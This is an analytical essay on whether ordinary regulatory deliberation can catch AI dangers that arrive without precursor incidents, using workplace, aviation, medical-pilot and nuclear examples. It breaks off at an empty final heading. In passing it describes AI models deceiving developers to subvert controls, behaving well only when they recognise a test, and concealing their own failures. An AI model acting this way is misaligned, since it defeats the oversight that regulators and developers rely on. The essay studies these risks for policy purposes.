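# Whether ordinary regulation can catch AI risks that come without precursor incidents

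## How ordinary regulation learns of a danger

Governments regulate dangerous products and activities mostly on evidence of past harm. An agency notices injuries or accidents, studies their causes, consults the people a rule would affect, weighs the rule's costs against its benefits and decides whether to adopt it. A court may then review the decision. This process, ordinary regulatory deliberation, produces most rules on workplace dust, aircraft and industrial chemicals. The question here is whether it can also catch a danger from artificial intelligence (AI) when no smaller accident comes first.

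The question matters most for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some writers expect such AI to arrive through many concrete decisions, each of which existing institutions can examine. Others reply that the worst outcomes, such as people losing control of a very capable system, may come without a precursor incident. A precursor incident is an earlier, smaller event with the same causes as the larger harm. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice does real damage, but its causes differ from those of a loss of control, so a regulator who studies the case will learn little about whether a more capable system would resist shutdown.

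Both sides make assumptions about how well the ordinary route works when a danger does leave evidence, and how long it takes.

### One rule from first evidence to enforcement

Cutting stone, brick or concrete releases fine crystalline silica, which causes lung cancer and silicosis, an incurable disease that scars the lungs. In 2016 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency for workplace safety, tightened its silica limit to 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air. OSHA's *US Labor Department announces final rule to improve U.S. workers' protection* (2016) notes that a labour secretary had named the dust a deadly hazard more than 80 years earlier. OSHA's first limits, set in 1971, were 100 micrograms in general industry and 250 in construction. NIOSH, the federal research institute for workplace health, recommended the 50-microgram limit in 1974, according to Safety+Health's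 *OSHA releases long-awaited final rule on silica*.

Most of the dates below come from *Status of Regulatory Efforts*, a chronology of the silica rule.

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From NIOSH's recommendation to OSHA's priority list | 1974 to 1994 | 20 years |
| From the priority list to the formal regulatory agenda | 1994 to 1997 | 3 years |
| Study, stakeholder meetings, small-business panel | 1997 to February 2011 | about 14 years |
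| White House review of the draft proposal | February 2011 to August 2013 | 30 months |
| Published proposal, written comments, public hearings | September 2013 to June 2014 | 9 months |
| Weighing the record and writing the final rule | mid-2014 to December 2015 | 18 months |
| White House review of the final rule | December 2015 to March 2016 | 3 months |
| Wait before enforcement in construction | March 2016 to September 2017 | 18 months |
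| Court review, alongside the wait | decision in December 2017 | 21 months after the rule |

The White House budget office had 120 days for its first review of the rule and overran by about 26 months. OSHA estimated that the rule would eventually prevent 642 deaths a year. By that estimate, the overrun corresponds to about 1,400 deaths, spread over the following decades.

Silica was slow, but other workplace standards have also taken many years. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, examined the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. They took 7 years and 9 months on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years for the rule on construction scaffolds. GAO started counting only when OSHA publicly announced work on a standard. Silica took about 19 years by that measure, and 42 years from the NIOSH recommendation. The officials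 and experts whom GAO interviewed blamed accumulated procedural requirements, shifting priorities and demanding judges. Some of the delay is avoidable, though, since the nine standards for which Congress or a court had set a timetable took 4 years and 7 months on average.

The procedure does help a rule survive legal challenges. Employers and unions both sued over the silica rule. In *North America's Building Trades Unions v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (2017), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected all of the industry's challenges. It sent back to OSHA only the question of protecting workers whose doctors advise them to stop working around the dust.

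The judgment also shows what kind of evidence the law requires. Before issuing a permanent standard, OSHA must find it more likely than not that long-term exposure at current levels presents a "significant risk" of material harm. As a rough guide, the Supreme Court has said that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death can reasonably count as significant, while one in a billion probably does not. OSHA could estimate the risk for silica. It calculated that exposure at the old general-industry limit over a 45-year working life would cause 11 extra silicosis deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with 7 at the new limit. For all non-cancerous lung disease, the figures were 85 and 44.

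Those estimates rest on studies of workers who had already fallen ill or died. An agency has no such studies for a hazard that has caused no casualties. However, the D.C. Circuit repeated that OSHA need not calculate an exact probability or come anywhere near scientific certainty, and judges allow it leeway "on the frontiers of scientific knowledge". Other statutes also set different tests. Still, an agency would have much less evidence for a danger supported only by argument than OSHA had for silica, which took four decades to regulate.

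OSHA can act faster by issuing an emergency temporary standard, but when GAO reported in 2012, the agency had not done so since 1983 because it found the evidence required by the statute too hard to assemble. Meanwhile, similar accidents kept happening. Testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, which handles labour law, described dust explosions that killed 13 workers at two plants. Federal chemical-accident investigators then recommended a rule. Two years later, there was still no rule in place when a sugar dust explosion at a Georgia refinery killed 14 people.

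### Aviation, the model case

Aviation is often cited, with good reason, as an example of regulators learning well from accidents. Planes fly the same routes many thousands of times, so a hazard that will eventually kill someone usually causes near misses for other crews first. A crash is obvious at once, and investigators can normally work out its cause.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 struck a mountaintop in Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), investigators then discovered that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same spot six weeks before and had narrowly missed the mountain. *NASA's ASRS Marking 40 Years* (Jackman, 2016) identifies the airline as United. United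 had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, responded by funding such a system. It asked NASA to operate the system because NASA neither disciplines pilots nor investigates crashes. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976, sixteen months after the accident. Pilots, controllers and mechanics voluntarily report their own near misses, and reporting does not expose them to punishment. An analyst removes identifying details, and if a report suggests a wider hazard, staff send an alert to an organisation with the authority to correct it. By NASA's count, the system has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. The reports contributed to the 1981 rule that bans idle talk in the cockpit at critical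 moments, and to the collision-avoidance equipment now aboard airliners.

Half a century of incident reporting did not prevent an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet from colliding over the Potomac River beside Washington's Reagan National Airport on 29 January 2025, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. Investigators counted 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial airplanes there from October 2021 to December 2024, out of 944,179 commercial operations (Michigan Public, 2025). In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

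The FAA held much of this data. Jennifer Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates US transport accidents. Her testimony to Congress, Homendy (2026), *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, describes an FAA system built to flag risky operations automatically. The system generated 874 reports for the Washington area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision, because they were mostly checking whether anyone had broken a regulation.

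The helicopter was above its permitted altitude that night, but the NTSB later calculated that a pilot who obeyed the published ceiling of 200 feet could still pass only about 75 feet below an airliner on approach to one of the runways. Looking for violations was therefore the wrong check, because it would not have flagged such a flight.

The tower's controllers had understood the danger. After a near miss in the same area in 2013, a working group of controllers proposed moving or eliminating that stretch of the helicopter route, and it made further proposals in later years. Members told investigators that senior management never told them why the FAA had not adopted the proposals. The group also asked for collision "hotspots" to be marked on the helicopter chart. According to Homendy, the FAA refused, saying that "hotspot" is a term for ground traffic. The FAA closed that stretch of the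 route after the collision.

A legible warning is a sign of danger that the responsible institution can see, understand and attribute to its cause at the time. It can be a document, such as NIOSH's recommendation on silica, as well as an accident. A warning shot is a precursor incident alarming enough that it might change policy, though it may not. The 2013 near miss, for example, alarmed the people closest to it, but policy did not change.

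### Three ways of lacking a usable precursor

When people say that a disaster came without warning they can mean quite different things, and the difference decides what would have helped.

Sometimes no precursor occurs. Damage to the ozone layer comes close, since chemists predicted it from theory before anyone had measured it. Better accident reporting doesn't help in such cases because there is nothing to report. The evidence has to come from theory, experiment or deliberate testing, and the regulator needs legal authority to act on it. Acting on such evidence can be awkward, as OSHA's "significant risk" test shows.

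In other cases a precursor occurs, but the people who need to know about it don't. TWA did not know about United's near miss in 1974, and the early effects of asbestos were hidden inside workers' bodies. The remedy is to detect precursors and tell others who are in danger. The reporting system of 1976 gave airlines a way to share this information.

People may also see the precursor but fail to connect it with the larger danger. On 4 November 2025 a UPS MD-11 cargo plane crashed just after take-off from Louisville, killing its three pilots and at least 11 people on the ground. Investigators found fatigue cracks in a structure that helped hold an engine to the wing. Boeing had written to MD-11 operators in 2011 about a bearing in that assembly, which had by then failed four times on three aircraft, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing 2011 Warning May Offer Clues Into 2025 UPS Jet Crash* (2026).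 But Boeing had concluded that a failure "would not result in a safety of flight condition", according to FlightGlobal, and it recommended inspections without requiring operators to replace the part. UPS did not act on the letter, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says UPS Didn't Act After 2011 Boeing Letter on Defect* (2026).

More reports would not have fixed that, because Boeing already had the failures on file but had misjudged what a broken bearing could lead to. Extra signals can even make matters worse. Homendy cites an estimate that 81 to 87 percent of controllers' conflict alerts are nuisance alerts, and a conflict alert was sounding in the background of 18 of the Washington controller's transmissions in the half hour before the collision. Connecting precursors requires someone whose job is to work out what a string of small events has in common, using criteria that do not depend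 on each reviewer's impression. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA for an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of such encounters.

Failure to act on a known danger is a separate problem. OSHA understood the danger of silica, and the Washington controllers had drawn the right conclusion about the helicopter route. Deadlines and clearer authority might have helped in both cases. We can learn little from either about dangers that have no precursor, except that even a precursor does not guarantee action.

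The legal definition of an AI incident partly determines what a regulator learns about. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions now in force. The EU's AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident", which it defines mainly by harm that has occurred, such as a death or serious damage to property, so near misses are not covered. California's law on the most capable models also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York has adopted the same definition.

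So if a model tricked its way past its developer's monitoring but did no damage, the developer would have to report it under California's definition but not under the European one. Sidhu and colleagues also found that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, of the kind that mature high-risk industries routinely run. American airlines were in roughly the same position in 1974. Such a system would reveal some precursors that now go unseen, but it would not help with dangers that have no precursors.

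## The argument that many concrete decisions will come first

The lack of a precursor would matter less if AI had to pass a long series of trials before anyone relied on it for something important. Regulators could learn from failures in those trials as they learn from near misses in aviation. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly, but over decades.

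Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it, rather than when companies develop it. Someone has to turn a new capability into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change how they work. Electric power barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around electricity.

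Narayanan and Kapoor expect high-stakes uses to spread especially slowly, because mistakes there can do serious harm. Epic, a hospital software company, offered a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly been predicting the disease from the treatment. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of testing on real roads could be only somewhat larger than the one before. Cruise expanded more aggressively than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record. It then lost its licence, which they consider a big part of why it fell behind.

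They apply the same reasoning to loss of control. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down and redesign it. A system that takes instructions too literally would fail in this way long before anyone considered letting it make consequential decisions.

If that is right, adopting AI cautiously will produce precursor incidents on purpose and with little harm. But a small failure is informative about a large one only if both have the same cause. Excessive literalness would probably show up in a task as small as a trip to the shop, but a system that behaved well because it recognised that it was on trial would pass. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, though they regard it as an engineering problem.

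### Checkpoints and small decisions

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make a related argument about extinction in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They point out that one species has generally wiped out another by competing for its resources, hunting it or altering its environment. To do without people, an AI system would need fully automated mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories. To kill people directly, it would need control of weapons of mass destruction. Even its effect on the climate would depend on how many data centres people built. They call these steps "natural checkpoints" and conclude that people will know in advance if the danger is becoming credible.

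Such checkpoints would be hard to miss, because a fully automated economy cannot appear overnight. But somebody has to be willing and able to say no at each one. The controllers at Washington's airport, for example, saw the danger but could not get the helicopter route moved. Richards and colleagues do not identify an institution that would decide when data centres or automated factories had gone too far.

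The idea of surviving dangerous technologies through many modest choices goes back to the nuclear age. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955), then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, considered how the world might live with nuclear weapons and, later, deliberate climate control. He rejected banning the dangerous technologies, because the same techniques had valuable uses and a ban would need worldwide enforcement. He thought abolishing war would be better, but the revulsion against war after the First World War had not survived the next serious crisis twenty years later. The only safeguard he could find was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

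Von Neumann reached this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. He ended by asking whether people could adjust fast enough, and he did not predict that they would get the decisions right. His most hopeful answer was that humanity had come through similar tests before, "after varying amounts of trouble". He also feared that even a minor nuclear invention could decide a war before anyone could devise a countermeasure.

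Caleb Watney, head of public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, revived the phrase for AI in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (2026). He expects institutions to keep revising their choices, partly because experts keep changing their minds. Two or three years earlier, AI safety researchers generally favoured training models on text that included alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what people intend. The emerging view is that this research should be left out, because models can learn from it how to evade the safeguards it describes. A law requiring the earlier practice might now be doing harm. Watney therefore wants institutions that learn quickly and keep their mistakes fixable. Among other things, he proposes an equivalent of the NTSB to investigate AI accidents and near misses.

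Watney also warns that AI will probably allow far less time than nuclear weapons did. Governments had about a quarter of a century to build nuclear treaties and agencies. Even so, they took eighteen years after Hiroshima to ban atmospheric tests, and at least twice, avoiding nuclear war depended on a single Soviet officer's judgement. Watney reports that researchers at AI companies see a realistic chance that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, will begin within 12 to 24 months. By comparison, OSHA's significant safety standards took nearly eight years on average.

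Watney expects the largest policy changes to come in bursts after a shock, as when the Soviet launch of Sputnik led the United States to create NASA. That fits poorly with a steady sequence of small decisions, and it means the biggest decisions would depend on something alarming happening first. But the shock need not hurt anyone. One possible trigger he gives is compelling evidence that an AI system inside a company has acted against its developers' intentions.

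### Five premises

These writers do not reduce their case to a list of premises, but in its strongest form it needs five:

1. AI capability grows in steps small enough to examine one at a time.
2. At each step, someone has to grant the system access or authority before it can do serious harm.
3. An institution that answers for the outcome can see that choice in time to influence it.
4. The evidence available at that moment is good enough to choose well.
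5. If the choice proves wrong, someone can reverse it before the harm becomes permanent.

A decision point is a moment when someone must choose whether to give an AI system more capability, access or authority. The argument requires these conditions to hold only at the decision points that lead to a catastrophe. Making many careful choices about medical software, for example, would not make up for a careless choice about a system that could do irreparable damage.

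Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption will be slow even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, so they do not think their case depends on gradual growth in capability. But gradual growth matters to regulators, because a trial of one system is poor evidence about a far more capable successor. If successors arrive before trials finish, regulators will base each decision on results from an obsolete system.

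Officials can also reasonably act on weak evidence when they can reverse the decision, because they can watch what happens and correct any mistake. Evidence about a danger without precursors will usually be weak, so ordinary institutions can cope with such a danger mainly where they can still reverse their decisions.

### A prescribing pilot in Utah

Utah has a procedure close to what the argument describes. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax specified state rules so a company can test an AI product. Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the state let Nolla Health's AI begin issuing initial prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system examines photographs of the patient's face and structured clinical data, then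 picks from a set of preapproved treatments. It can prescribe only topical treatments, and only to adults whose acne is not severe.

Oversight loosens in stages. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards each day. In the third stage, a doctor checks a weekly sample. The pilot ends after a year.

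The system needs someone's permission. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can relax a rule only if the head of the agency that regulates the profession also signs. The system also gains authority in small steps, but that is different from gaining capability in small steps. If Nolla replaced the underlying model with a much more capable one halfway through, the record from the first 100 patients would be weaker evidence of what the new one might do.

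An accountable institution could see the choice too, although Utah handled that badly in an earlier pilot. In January 2026 the state made an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused. Officials pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that other medical professionals had reviewed the plan and that a doctor still approved every renewal. Doctronic also had to report monthly, and the AI office could change or cancel the pilot. The officials promised to involve the board more in future. Nolla says it worked with the board before its own launch, so Utah appears to have corrected the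 mistake within months.

The evidence is good enough for some purposes. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. The sample was small and the doctors reported the data themselves. Nolla says clinicians agree with more than 96 percent of its own system's recommendations.

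Agreement rates reveal common errors, but detecting rare ones takes more cases. If a system makes a dangerous choice for a proportion *p* of patients, the chance of seeing no such choice among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5 percent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. So even if doctors caught every dangerous error and found none in 500 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent, or one patient in 167, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Utah can probably accept that uncertainty for acne creams, but a regulator could not accept it for a system whose rare failures might each kill thousands of people.

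Mistakes in this pilot are also easy to undo. A patient can stop using a cream, and the state's permission expires unless officials extend it. The contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), leaves people who are physically harmed free to seek remedies under any law it does not waive. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state cannot waive federal law, and she raised the still-open question of whether the product is a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should have reviewed first.

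Utah is already turning this experience into general rules. On 24 November 2026, less than eleven months after the Doctronic agreement, the state's AI office posted draft legislation for clinical AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft sorts systems by what they do before a clinician decides. A review counts as "meaningful" only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. By that definition, Nolla's system no longer has meaningful review after its 100th patient.

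The pilot therefore meets the argument's premises about permission, visibility and reversal, and it gives decent evidence about common errors, but it does not test what happens when capability jumps. Officials also chose a task in which mistakes are mild and affect one patient at a time, so success in Utah is weak evidence about systems whose failures would spread.

### Limits that Narayanan and Kapoor set themselves

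Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. This is a large omission for an argument about catastrophe. Von Neumann was writing largely about weapons when he placed his hope in small decisions, and armed forces have strong reasons to hide such decisions from outsiders.

Slow adoption by careful organisations does not restrain attackers either. A criminal who has downloaded an AI model needs no hospital's or ministry's approval to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat misuse separately and rely mainly on other defences. They argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email often lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, so most of the protection has to come from email filters and browser safeguards. They also want society to prepare for shocks such as a sudden rise in attackers' capabilities or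 the theft of a company's model. Their general remedy is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. Their optimism about misuse therefore depends on strong defences and hardly at all on decision points.

Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that regulators were slow to act on social media. When a car crashes, people can usually trace the harm to a product fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. The harms attributed to recommendation algorithms are far harder to trace, and researchers still dispute them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Where AI resembles social media, an institution may know about the decision to deploy it and still get no clear warning afterwards.

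One of their success stories has a similar weakness. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, as an example of regulators dealing with a new high-stakes use. But regulators introduced the new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far, after the crash, so the case shows institutions learning from a precursor incident.

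### Who sets the pace of adoption

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, disputes the claim that adoption is slow. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass human abilities. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), he and his colleagues argue that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals buying sepsis software, when the boldest adopters determine how quickly AI spreads.

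Their examples are mostly of people who started using AI without waiting for an institution to approve it. They cite a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in one year. In July 2025 the social network X updated its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company took Grok down briefly, and after it returned, millions of people went on asking it factual questions. This was the kind of small public failure that the argument from trials requires, and it barely slowed adoption.

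Narayanan and Kapoor answered part of this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) by distinguishing deployment, which gives people access to a capability, from diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on a given day. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. Doctors remain liable for malpractice if they follow bad advice.

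The two surveys of doctors evidently counted different things, and both predate much more capable systems, so neither shows how fast adoption is now. Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively that wide use need not be reckless. But Alexander's examples weaken the premise that someone must grant authority at each step. Nolla's system needed a state waiver before it could prescribe a cream, but a doctor can ask a chatbot for a treatment plan without one. If doctors gradually stop questioning the answers, authority will have passed to the chatbot without anyone deciding that it should. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this danger in another context, warning that a person who must approve every AI decision may become a rubber stamp.

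The two sides also disagree about how quickly AI can learn high-stakes tasks. Alexander and his colleagues note that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months. They infer that self-driving cars took decades because AI learned inefficiently from its data, which later systems might not do. This is a fair objection to treating twenty years as a natural limit. But faster learning would not remove the need to demonstrate safety. By the calculation above, showing with 95 percent confidence that a dangerous error affects fewer than one case in a thousand takes about 3,000 cases without that error, however fast the system learned. A company running many copies at once might collect those cases in a day, but harms that take longer to appear would not show up in them.

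Whether the boldest adopter matters more than the typical one depends largely on how far the harm spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect accidents to be mainly local, and compare AI to nuclear power, where countries that neglect safety suffer most of the consequences themselves. If a reckless hospital harms only its own patients, the total damage depends mostly on how hospitals in general behave. But other organisations' caution offers little protection if one organisation's mistake can spread across the world.

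Alexander and his colleagues are most concerned about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are skilled at using their own models and face little regulation of how they use them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system cannot remove the obstacles outside the laboratory by improving its own design. It would still need real-world experiments, and other organisations would still have to let it act. But they admit in their follow-up that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

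### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. The researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, as the statement is titled in Asterisk, lists eleven points of agreement, several of which directly concern the five premises.

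In the statement, "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) means systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the most capable people, and that can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Both camps agree that AI will be a normal technology before that point, with industries handing over tasks gradually as they come to trust the systems. The *AI 2027* writers therefore accept, for weaker AI, much of the argument that many concrete decisions will come first.

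In return, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, the result will not be normal. Their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. They do not expect this, because they think strong AGI would have to learn from long experience in the real world, which would slow its arrival. The *AI 2027* writers think strong AGI is more likely than not within the decade. When they signed, they individually gave it an even chance by 2030, 2033 and 2035.

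Both camps also doubt that the evidence will be good enough when a decision has to be made. According to Asterisk, they expect AI systems to keep acting against people's intentions, often in ways that tests do not detect. They therefore advise treating every system as possibly misaligned and not giving any system enough power to cause a catastrophe. They say current systems should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. A regulator could follow that advice without first proving that a particular system is dangerous.

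They agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, because outsiders could not oversee decisions they did not know about. They want AI companies to publish information about capabilities and safety incidents quickly, and independent auditors to evaluate systems during training as well as at the end. Those checks would begin before anyone asked a hospital or a ministry to adopt the system, which is earlier than one might expect from an argument centred on deployment.

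## What the absence of incidents shows

No AI system has yet escaped human control and caused a catastrophe. This record would be reassuring if dangerous systems reliably failed in small ways first, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but a danger without precursors would leave the same record. AI systems have misbehaved in smaller ways, and people disagree about which of those incidents count as precursors. How reassuring the record is depends on how likely a dangerous system would have been to cause noticeable trouble by now.

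Nuclear regulators face a similar problem, because serious reactor accidents are too rare to give a reliable estimate of risk. They have spent more than four decades learning from events that did not become serious accidents.

### How nuclear regulators use near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates how close individual events at nuclear plants came to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and may melt. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the method. Plants must report failures of safety equipment and unplanned shutdowns. Engineers at a national laboratory screen the reports and discard about 85 percent. For the rest, an analyst uses a computer model of the plant that maps the combinations of failures that lead to core damage. The analyst enters the failures that occurred and recalculates the probability that the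 rest of a combination would have followed. The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

In March 1975 an engineer at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to electrical cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire disabled every emergency core cooling system in one reactor. Operators cooled the reactor by other means and the core was not damaged, but the NRC puts the chance of core damage at 40 percent. Three years later, an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California cut off the reactor's main water supply, and the NRC puts the chance of core damage there at 30 percent. A count of core-damage accidents would include neither event, although their probabilities add up to 0.7 expected accidents.

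The Three Mile Island accident happened in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, and the NRC set up its precursor programme that summer. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, recounts that the first study examined about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. It estimated 2.3 severe core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. American plants had by then run for more than 400 reactor-years, so the estimate implies roughly one accident, which matches the number that had occurred. However, the study came out in 1982, after the accident, so it was not a prediction.

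Three Mile Island also had a close precursor. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* describes an event in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open and coolant escaped. One gauge misleadingly showed the water level rising, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency water supply. There was no serious harm because the reactor was at only 9 percent power and a second valve was closed within about 20 minutes. At Three Mile Island, another relief valve stuck open and operators again cut back the emergency water, but the leak lasted more than two hours and much of the core was uncovered.

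More than a year before the accident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote that the Davis-Besse event would quite possibly have damaged the fuel if the reactor had been at full power. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility raised related concerns, but nobody passed the correct instructions to the plants.

The NRC later assigned the Davis-Besse event a probability of only one in a thousand, and it assigned higher probabilities to more than 20 other events that preceded Three Mile Island. A regulator working down the list would therefore have looked at those events first. The engineer's warning was more useful than the score because he asked what the same failure would do under harsher conditions.

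*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts ten precursors in 2024 and 74 over the decade, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Two of those 74 events account for about 65 percent of the total risk. The number of small events can therefore fall while risk stays steady or rises, if the few events that matter most do not become rarer.

American nuclear power has two advantages that AI lacks. Reporting is compulsory, and the NRC keeps inspectors permanently at every plant, so Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". Analysts also have a good model of how core damage happens. Sattison considers this essential, because analysts who do not know the ways an accident could happen cannot recognise an event as a step towards one. Nobody yet has a tested model of how people could lose control of an AI system.

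### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who studied industrial accident records, had a much simpler method. In 1931 he proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 incidents without injury. Safety managers drew this as a triangle, and many inferred that reducing the incidents at the bottom would reduce the major injuries at the top. Yorio and Moore (2018) point out in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* that his original data are unavailable, so nobody can now check the figures.

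The triangle combines two claims. Small accidents are more common than large ones, which hardly anyone disputes. The contested claim is that both have the same causes, so preventing the small ones also prevents the large ones.

*Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, a study of seven multinational companies published by the American Society of Safety Professionals, found that the second claim often fails. There was no constant ratio between minor and serious injuries, and only 21 percent of reported cases could realistically have killed or gravely injured someone. The researchers compared the causes of 55 cases that had this potential with 35 that did not. Breakdowns in life-saving rules and programmes explained 42 percent of the first group and none of the second. An employer who prevented back strains and stumbles could therefore greatly reduce its injury rate and leave the lethal hazards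 in place. National figures fit that account. Over ten years, the US rate of non-fatal injuries fell by 34 percent, while the fatality rate fell by only 12.5 percent.

Some good evidence also supports Heinrich. Yorio and Moore followed more than 25,000 American mines from 2000 to 2012. Mines with more low-severity incidents in one year were more likely to have a death in the next, and the link was generally stronger for more severe incidents. The injuries formed a neat triangle only under some ways of dividing them by severity. Mines may suit the theory unusually well because they must report roof falls, fires and explosions even if nobody is hurt, and roof falls have much the same causes whether or not they kill anyone.

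The study of the seven companies deliberately left out explosions and other disasters with many deaths, which resemble the feared AI cases more closely than a fall from a scaffold. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. The following year John Mogford, a senior BP executive, warned other engineers not to "get seduced by personal accident measures". The trade magazine ISHN quotes him as saying that such measures have their uses but give no warning of events like that explosion.

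### When small events predict large ones

Small events are a good guide to large ones when both have the same cause, there have been many independent trials, failures are visible, and nobody is hiding them. Commercial flying and mine roofs largely meet these conditions.

The absence of incidents is weaker evidence of safety for AI. A popular model may answer millions of questions a day, but every copy has the same learned parameters. If those parameters contain a flaw that appears only under some rare condition, a million uses without that condition do not test for it. When the condition does arise, many copies may fail together, as the cooling systems did at Browns Ferry. Engineers had installed several so that one could fail safely, but a single fire disabled them all.

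Many AI failures are also hard to detect. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. That analysis covers only failures that were eventually noticed. An AI company may have commercial reasons to keep quiet about a failure, and a sufficiently capable model might conceal one itself.

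### Putting numbers on silence

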